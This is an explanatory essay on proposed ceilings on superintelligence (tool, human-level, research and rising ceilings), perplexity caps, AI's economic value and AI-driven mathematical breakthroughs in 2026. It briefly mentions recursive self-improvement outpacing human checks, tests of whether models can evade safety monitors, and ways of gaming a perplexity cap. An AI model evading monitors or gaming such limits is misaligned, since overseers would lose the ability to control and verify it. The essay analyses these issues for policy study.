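# How Much of AI's Economic and Scientific Value Requires Superintelligence

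## What would a ceiling on superintelligence forbid?

A ceiling on superintelligence is an agreed limit on how capable artificial intelligence may become, with AI below the limit still legal. Proposals for such a limit multiplied in 2025 and 2026. The first came from scientists and campaigners who feared that people would lose control of machines much smarter than themselves. By late 2026, leaders of some of the companies building the most capable systems were also proposing limits. Critics answer that a ceiling would deprive the world of economic growth, cures and discoveries, and would weaken the military of any country that accepted it. The size of these losses depends on where the limit is set, and the proposals set it at very different levels.

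### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts little by little until the system scores well at some task. Narrow AI learns one task or a few closely related ones. For example, AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than any person can. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, handles many tasks, including some that its makers never trained it for.

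Terms for more capable systems are used loosely, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives usable definitions. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He defines an "expert-competitive" system as one that does most tasks as well as a human expert, with limited independence. Full artificial general intelligence, or AGI, does roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level, without help. Superintelligence far surpasses people in every domain and outperforms their combined expertise.

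The strongest AI systems of December 2026 perform at different levels on different tasks. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still get wrong some questions that most people find easy. Aguirre expected this in 2025, arguing that "human level" is a poor yardstick because people differ so much and because a machine can be far ahead at one skill while lagging at another. A law that stops AI "at human level" therefore has to specify which tasks it covers.

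### Four places to draw the line

The proposals fall into four groups. The sorting and the names are this text's own, and some proposals straddle two groups.

**The tool ceiling** is the strictest. It forbids any system that is highly autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. Aguirre defines the three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't deliberately trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only in generality.

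Tool AI remains legal, meaning systems that stay under human direction and lack at least one of the three properties. Aguirre adds two requirements. People must stay centrally involved in what the system does and keep the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its maker must supply a guarantee that includes a numerical chance of failure and a reason to believe it, as aircraft engineers do.

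Aguirre would let a developer build a system with the triple combination after a regulator approved its safety plan, and release it after guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stayed below a set level. Until then the developer would be liable for any harm even without fault, and executives could face personal penalties. Aguirre hopes companies will choose not to build such systems. The flat prohibition is on models that use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10^20 a second when running, and it would hold unless governments agreed to lift the cap.

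That training cap, written in 2025 to stop superintelligence, would probably have let through most of the best models of 2026. When Aguirre wrote, no system had reached the cap, and it looked like a limit just above the frontier. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is under a tenth of the cap. The true gap may be smaller, because Aguirre counts more computing than usual, including that behind any model that supplied training data. Aguirre also foresaw that better algorithms might force the cap down.

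**The human-level ceiling** is looser. It would allow AI to match the best human experts at any task, in any number of copies, but not to surpass them across the board. The closest public proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would not cover a system that merely equals them. The Statement contains no test, threshold or means of enforcement.

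A year later, Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, wanted to limit how intelligent future systems may become, which could amount to a ban on superhuman ones. The event's rules kept Newton from naming the speakers. Newton added that nobody yet has the power to enforce such a limit, and that the US government opposes one.

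**The research ceiling** forbids AI systems from automating the research that produces better AI, but allows them to do other work. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors faster than people can check them. No leading company has proposed a complete ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a "speed limit" on self-improvement. According to Faisal, Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. A complete ban would be hard to enforce because the same coding agent can build a shopping site or a training algorithm, and an inspector would have to see the work itself to tell which.

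**The rising ceiling** is a limit above human level that could be raised as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed it on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

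In 2023, Altman and Brockman, with OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to prevent anyone from building it would be hard and "unintuitively risky", since the benefits were too large, the costs were falling too fast and too many groups were already building it. Three years later, Altman and Brockman changed their position, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

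Constantin notes that the new proposal does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That description is fair for now, but it would be too harsh if the thresholds had numbers and an inspector.

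### Perplexity, and why Anthropic objects

OpenAI does have a measure in mind. A language model starts its training by reading enormous amounts of text and learning to predict what comes next, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity is a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on through N pieces, then

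$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible score. Perplexity and loss rise and fall together, so people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably.

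A model's score at predicting words can track its intelligence because good predictions take knowledge. For example, following a proof helps a model predict the last line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods for building AI mostly harness the intelligence that learning to predict words creates. He published OpenAI's scores, which companies usually keep private, and proposed that developers agree not to cross certain score levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

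The published curve also shows the measure's weakness. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the gain came from the stages after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good marks.

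Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, built on this point in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Faisal's account of the figures, three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them and scores 137. A cap on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

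Kaplan also objects to the incentives a cap on pretraining would create. Companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this method has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies. The rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI hardly weakens Kaplan's case, since the most telling numbers are about OpenAI's models and Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't measure progress after pretraining.

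*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) examines models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of the frontier's rate. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

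Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would still welcome the limit, but they find further loopholes. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity, and so meet the limit, even if it were otherwise brilliant. Subtler tricks would be harder to catch. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. A limit with these loopholes would provide less protection than it appears to, but it would also block fewer of AI's benefits.

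### One product, four verdicts

The four ceilings differ on whether they would forbid some ordinary products. The table applies each ceiling to four examples, using its proponents' description of the rule and inference where that description leaves gaps.

| | Tool ceiling | Human-level ceiling | Research ceiling | Rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
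| Coding agent | Legal if narrow or closely supervised | Legal | Legal, except for AI research | Legal below the current threshold |
| A million copies of an expert-level researcher | Banned | Legal | Legal, except for AI research | Probably legal |
| A system beyond all experts | Banned | Banned | Legal if people did the research behind it | Legal once safeguards pass |

Every version of the ceiling would allow the predictor, because it does only one thing. The coding agent is harder to classify. The best agents of 2026 work for hours without supervision, use general-purpose models and reach expert level in several fields, so a strict regulator applying Aguirre's test might find all three properties in a product already on sale. Its maker could keep it legal by restricting it to code or by having a person approve its main steps.

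The ceilings differ most in how they treat the million researchers. Aguirre's limit on running speed would forbid them even without the three-part test. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text at human speed, so a million copies working together would need ten to a hundred times the permitted 10^20. The human-level ceiling would allow them, since no single copy outperforms the best people. A limit based only on perplexity would also allow them, because a model's perplexity stays the same however many copies run. Whether the million researchers amount to a superintelligence is open to dispute, because Aguirre's definition counts superiority in speed as well as quality, and a large enough group of fast experts would meet it. Newton mentions limits on the number of copies as a separate option.

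The research ceiling in the bottom row still allows superintelligence. It rules out what may be the fastest route but leaves open the slower one, in which human researchers do the work.

### What "forgone value" means

Forgone value is the difference between what the world would gain without a ceiling and what it would gain with one. It excludes any benefit that legal AI would deliver just as soon, so its size depends heavily on whether Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark are right that tools can supply nearly all the benefits. For a research ceiling, it includes any gains from automated AI research that human researchers could not have produced. It does not account for disasters that a ceiling might prevent, since preventing them would be a benefit of the ceiling.

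A ceiling on superintelligence could delay a benefit or prevent it permanently. Suppose that only AI above the ceiling could currently find a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. If the ceiling lifts after ten years and the treatment follows at once, the delay leads to a million preventable deaths. If the ceiling never lifts and nobody finds the treatment another way, the preventable deaths continue at 100,000 a year.

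Nearly everyone who proposes a ceiling describes its downside as delay. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait until it knows how to proceed safely and that almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime, who lose the benefit permanently. The conditions for lifting a ceiling matter just as much. OpenAI's thresholds would move whenever developers showed adequate safeguards, while the Statement on Superintelligence requires both a scientific consensus and strong public support, and either could take decades or never come.

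## How much economic value can AI below the ceiling still deliver?

Supporters of the strictest ceiling say that it would sacrifice very little value. Aguirre argues that by stopping short of superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little". On this view, companies and researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Many of the strongest systems, such as those that recognize speech or predict the outcomes of experiments, are narrow and need far less computing than the proposed caps allow. Where a job needs breadth, engineers could combine several limited AI components with ordinary software. The combined system would be general and capable, but no single component would come close to AGI, and people could monitor what passed between them. Aguirre adds that science already has its geniuses, and better tools would let them do more.

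Aguirre concedes only one loss outright, slower cures, and doesn't estimate how much slower. He argues that medical advances would be of little use if unstable AI led to war or social collapse, so people equipped with AI tools should try to find cures first. He also gives no figures for the benefits he expects from these tools.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has made the same case to larger audiences. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reports that at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, he promised an inspiring future with tool AI and called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". A month earlier, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he wrote that tool AI could revolutionize medicine, cut road deaths, speed up clean energy and give everyone customized education.

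In 2025 Tegmark gave a talk titled "The 95% AI". The 95% is the share of Americans who prefer problem-solving tools to a superintelligence that could make people obsolete, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary that the organizers generated with AI from a machine transcript. Tegmark also said in a 2025 interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, that most people want controllable tools for ends such as curing cancer and eliminating traffic accidents. Both claims are about what people want, so they are not evidence that tools can cure cancer or deliver 95% of AI's benefits.

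The claim also depends on how "tool" is defined. In *The Hopium Wars*, tool AI means AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. By this definition, AGI is not a tool only because nobody yet knows how to control it. Tool AI in this broad sense can deliver almost any benefit that is safe to have, and the only loss is delay. Tegmark thinks beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. Aguirre makes a stronger claim, because his tools must lack at least one of autonomy, generality and expert-level capability.

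In Tegmark's method for building safe tools, a person writes an exact specification, a powerful but untrusted AI writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple checker verifies the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people needn't trust or understand the AI. The method suits software whose purpose can be stated exactly, such as a program that sorts records, but nobody has an exact specification for good legal advice. The powerful AI that writes the tools must also be legal, so under a tool ceiling it would have to be narrow or closely supervised.

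### Putting a number on existing AI

Aguirre and Tegmark don't measure the economic value of AI below the ceiling, but economists have tried to do so for AI that already exists. The best-known attempt is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, which uses Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, when a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. The gain appears as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

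Acemoglu needed four numbers.

1. **Tasks that AI could help with: 19.9 percent of the economy.** He derived this from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), in which human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, with or without extra software, could halve the time a task takes.
2. **The part worth automating within ten years: 23 percent of those tasks.** This comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, and found that most of the work it could do was still cheaper to leave to people.
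3. **Labor cost saved on each task: 27 percent.** Here he averaged two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour.
4. **Labor's share of the cost of those tasks: about 53.5 percent.** The rest is mainly capital, which the saved hours don't reduce.

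Multiplying them gives

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

or a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53 percent, on the grounds that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success. He left out the possibility that AI would transform science, which he thought unlikely to affect output much within ten years.

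Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same multiplication in *AI and Growth* (2024) and reached a figure about ten times higher. They read the evidence on the first three inputs more generously and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to productivity growth each year, with a median of 0.68. Their lowest case is close to Acemoglu's. Because the inputs are multiplied, small differences in each can change the total substantially. If AI could help with 60 percent of tasks, half of them were worth automating, the saving was 40 percent and labor's share was 57 percent, the total over ten years would be 6.8 percent. Aghion and Bunel also estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it followed the pattern of electricity in the 1920s or computers around 2000.

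Later estimates fall across the same range. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations, had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional working alone, and concluded that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. In January 2026, it cut the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks that Claude fails. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because Claude is judging its own usefulness for the company that sells it, and the method misses the time people spend checking the work after the chat ends.

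| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year, in percentage points | Gain over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton | Output | 0.15 on average | 1.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | Productivity | 0.68 | About 7% |
| Anthropic, revised | Labor productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 | About 10 to 13% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since labor productivity usually rises more than TFP. The estimates differ mostly because of their inputs, and AI progress has made three of Acemoglu's four outdated. The list of exposed tasks dates from 2023, when raters were picturing a chatbot that answered questions, but the agents of 2026 finish programming jobs that would take a person a day. The 23 percent comes from image systems that each firm had to pay to build or adapt, whereas a firm can now rent a general-purpose model and instruct it in plain English. The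 27 percent comes from assistants that helped a person do a task, but some of today's agents do the whole task while the person does something else. The fourth input, labor's share, is less likely to have changed.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI could now help with 40 percent of tasks, that half of those were worth automating, and that the saving was 50 percent. With Acemoglu's labor share, the gain would be 5.4 percent over the decade, about eight times the original result. The method is less reliable for larger changes, because Hulten's theorem holds for small improvements, and after a large one the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall gain.

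These figures all describe AI that existed when economists made the estimates, so a ceiling would preserve almost all of the value they measure. They don't measure the value that a ceiling would rule out. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts ranging from marginal gains to explosive growth and found that the forecasters mostly had different technologies in mind. The high forecasts assume AGI that replaces human labor and improves itself. The low forecasts consider recent models such as GPT-4 and include limits such as slow adoption. Acemoglu's low estimate therefore doesn't settle the case for a tool ceiling. If existing AI is worth less than 1 percent of output, then either AI as a whole is a modest technology and a ceiling would cost little, or most of its value comes from systems that nobody had built in 2024,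 only some of which would be legal tools.

### What people and firms have gained so far

Adoption has been fast by the standards of past technologies, but the measured gains are small. In a nationally representative survey of American adults under 65, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) found that 54.6 percent had used generative AI by August 2025, up ten percentage points in a year. Workers reported time savings equal to about 1.6 percent of all working hours. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and they don't always use the saved time to produce something else.

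Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In the summer of 2025, about 9 percent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. When the bureau broadened the question that autumn to cover any business function, the share was 17 or 18 percent. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70 percent of firms used AI in some way, but more than 80 percent reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

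Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked survey answers to official pay records for 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. A comparison of workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. The data end in 2024, before capable agents existed, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about AI in 2026.

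Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, show how quickly such results go out of date. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that the returning programmers were about 18 percent faster with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was larger, because many programmers had withheld tasks from the trial that they were unwilling to do without AI.

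AI's effects on whole economies remain hard to see. In a 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, the economist Noah Smith described AI that solves mathematical problems people had failed to solve for decades, alongside decent but unspectacular productivity growth and little disruption to employment. Some of the people he quotes are surprised that such capable machines have changed daily life so little. Part of the explanation is that mathematics is a tiny share of the economy, and superhuman ability in it doesn't carry over to work such as running a hotel.

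### Why firms take years to use what exists

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, has usually been slow. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how American factories adopted electricity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of their mechanical power, and it took about two decades to reach half. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged, including the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor, so factories could spread out on a single floor with machines placed in the order of the work. Owners had to build new plants and retrain their staff, and many waited until the old plants wore out.

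Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar path. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish invention (new AI methods and better models), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (adoption by people and firms), each with its own speed limit. In a legal example from a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use that tool is diffusion. New models can appear every few months while diffusion has hardly begun.

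Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from Epic, an American medical records company, that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Hospitals that learn of such failures have good reason to test the next tool for a long time.

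The essay's argument about adoption has held up better than its title. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take self-improving AI seriously. They still hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace of adoption more than AI's capabilities will. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions unchanged.

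Kapoor and colleagues also observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that capability decides everything, and so concentrate on slowing capability. This is true of many supporters of a ceiling. If organizations set the pace of AI's effects, a ceiling would cost the economy less than AI companies fear, but it would also protect people less than its supporters hope. Kapoor and colleagues would rather work on the obstacles themselves, for example by asking whether regulators could make drug testing faster without making it less safe.

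Some obstacles are political, and intelligence alone doesn't remove them, whether it comes from a tool or a superintelligence. Second Thoughts' *What Will AI Do For Us In The Near Term?*, written in the GPT-4 period, lists housing shortages and traffic jams among the problems that AI short of general intelligence would do little to solve. It quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who points out that if elevators didn't exist, people would expect their invention to end the housing shortage. Elevators do exist, but the law bars apartment buildings from most American land.

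### Would smarter AI spread faster?

Slow diffusion favors a ceiling only if better systems would spread just as slowly. If firms need twenty years to absorb the AI of 2026, a pause in capability leaves them with plenty to do, and Aguirre is right that most of the value has yet to be realized.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which joins a company much as a new employee does, reads the documents, asks colleagues questions and uses the same software. A company using a chatbot has to choose its tasks, connect it to company files and check its answers. But a company that can hire people already knows how to use a drop-in worker. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor because it couldn't adapt to the factory, while an AI that adapts by itself might not require rebuilding.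 *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, similarly argues that gradual early impacts don't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

METR's two trials give this argument some support. The programmers worked in much the same way in both, and better tools alone seem to have turned a productivity loss into a gain. But software is close to the best case for easy adoption, because the work is entirely digital and a programmer can test the result in minutes. A hospital or a bank also has to satisfy regulators and insurers, however capable its AI is. Smarter systems would probably remove the difficulty of fitting AI into a business sooner than the difficulty of getting permission to rely on it.

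The output lost to a ceiling in its early years depends on how quickly AI spreads. Suppose that AI below the ceiling would eventually raise output by 10 percent, that AI above it would raise output by 20 percent, and that both would spread at a steady rate over twenty years. After five years, a quarter of each gain would have arrived, so the output lost to the ceiling would be 2.5 percent. After twenty years, the loss would be the full 10 percent. Slow diffusion therefore postpones most of the loss, and a ceiling lifted after five years would sacrifice fairly little output. If the stronger AI instead spread in ten years, half its gain would have arrived after five, and the loss would already be 7.5 percent.

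The drop-in worker doesn't have to be a superintelligence, however. It needs to be general enough to learn an unfamiliar job, independent enough to work without constant instructions, and about as competent as the trained professionals around it. A human-level ceiling would allow such a system, but the tool ceiling, which is the strictest, would forbid it because Aguirre doesn't want those three properties in one system. If Aschenbrenner is right, the tool ceiling would make AI spread much more slowly, as well as ruling out abilities that no person has. A firm could keep the system legal by having a person approve each main step, but it would then need enough people to do the approving and would have to organize the work around them.

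Tool AI might also speed up diffusion by helping firms develop unwritten know-how, which Smith says accounts for much of what makes a factory good. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that few if any rivals can match, and Smith believes that even its own staff couldn't fully explain how, because each employee knows different tricks. Rare-earth refining in China depends on similar know-how, built up over four decades. A lagging refiner could record its workers and equipment with cameras and sensors, have AI look for small improvements, and try them one after another. The AI would need to process a lot of data quickly, but it wouldn't need to be smarter than the staff. It could be narrow, and managers could decide which changes to keep, so it would fit under the tool ceiling. This is still a conjecture, and the firms with the most to gain may be the least able to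 pay for the sensors.

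## Which sciences would gain from AI smarter than any human?

Acemoglu left science out of his estimate of AI's value, and critics of a ceiling expect some of the largest losses there. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most careful version of their argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He starts with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, where the returns to intelligence in a task are how much faster or better it goes when whoever does it is smarter.

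Amodei lists five things that can hold back a task however intelligent the worker is. Processes in the outside world take time, since cells grow no faster for a better scientist and many experiments must wait for earlier results. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers. Human constraints, such as clinical trial rules and people's habits, slow ideas that work. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

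Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen over time, as intelligence "routes around" them. AI might get around the slowness of the outside world by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, missing data by designing instruments to collect it, and human constraints by helping to improve the system of clinical trials. His answer for complexity is weaker. He says better measuring tools have sometimes helped biologists deal with it. He considers the key question to be how fast the limits loosen and in what order, but he gives no timetable, so his argument can't show how much would be lost under a ten-year ceiling.

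The system Amodei has in mind would also exceed the strictest ceiling, the tool ceiling, which forbids combining autonomy, generality and high capability. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The system would probably exceed the human-level ceiling too, since Amodei wants it to be better at computer-based work than the most capable people alive.

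### Mathematics, where thought is the main limit

Mathematicians need no laboratory and rarely have to wait for the outside world. A computer can check a proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Tegmark's approach, in which machines write proofs and simple programs check them, suits mathematics better than almost any other field. Theoretical computer science, which studies how many steps a computation needs, works similarly. If greater intelligence brings large gains in any field, it should do so in these two, and the results of 2026 suggest that it does.

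Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to model how fluids move. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that they do, provided that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working at once, found the solution in 88 hours. A weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

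The few decisions people made during the run mattered. OpenAI staff asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without friction. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, showed them the frictionless solution and later shared the best ideas between groups.

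Mathematicians had also laid the groundwork. Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with seeing that the outside force, a term most experts ignored, might be the way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used their approach to solve a version of the frictionless problem in August, with help from Anthropic's models. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors that turned out to be about this work, but says neither its staff nor its agents saw any of it before publication.

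The tool ceiling would have barred OpenAI's system because its agents worked for hours without significant supervision, used a general model and outperformed experts. The agents might also have exceeded Aguirre's limit on running speed. He estimates that 10,000 copies of GPT-4 running at human speed would need 10^19 to 10^20 operations a second, so at ten times human speed they would reach or pass his cap of 10^20.

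The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. It dates from 1859 and puts a tight bound on the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day, and it passed. As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s.

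In an account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the search to a similar setting where they might work for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude suggested a decisive step that Alpöge says would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A lenient regulator might call Claude a legal tool because Alpöge directed the work, but a strict one would reply that he no longer kept the key decisions near the end, and keeping them is Aguirre's test.

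People contributed least to the search for faster algorithms. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and phones and MRI scanners compute it constantly. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n measurements. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) explains a method OpenAI published in October 2026 that takes n (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10^−13. It was one of 372 mathematical results released together. OpenAI says that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

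OpenAI soon had a far larger improvement. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes its proof on 24 November that the true minimum, counting only arithmetic operations, is about n times the square root of log n. The same day, OpenAI settled a question about multiplying two square tables of numbers, the main operation inside neural networks. For tables with n rows, the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, while the best possible method takes about n^2.25, according to Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

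These agents still relied on earlier human work. The October release also included a faster way to multiply whole numbers, which extends an algorithm that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021. Harvey nevertheless concludes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that AI now solves hard mathematical problems "far better than any human". He worked hard for two weeks to understand a small fraction of one paper, while Claude appeared to absorb the whole paper in minutes.

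A single agent working for hours with a general model would also exceed the tool ceiling. But the human-level ceiling would have allowed all three systems, because they had surpassed people at only one kind of work. Williams suggests that such models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

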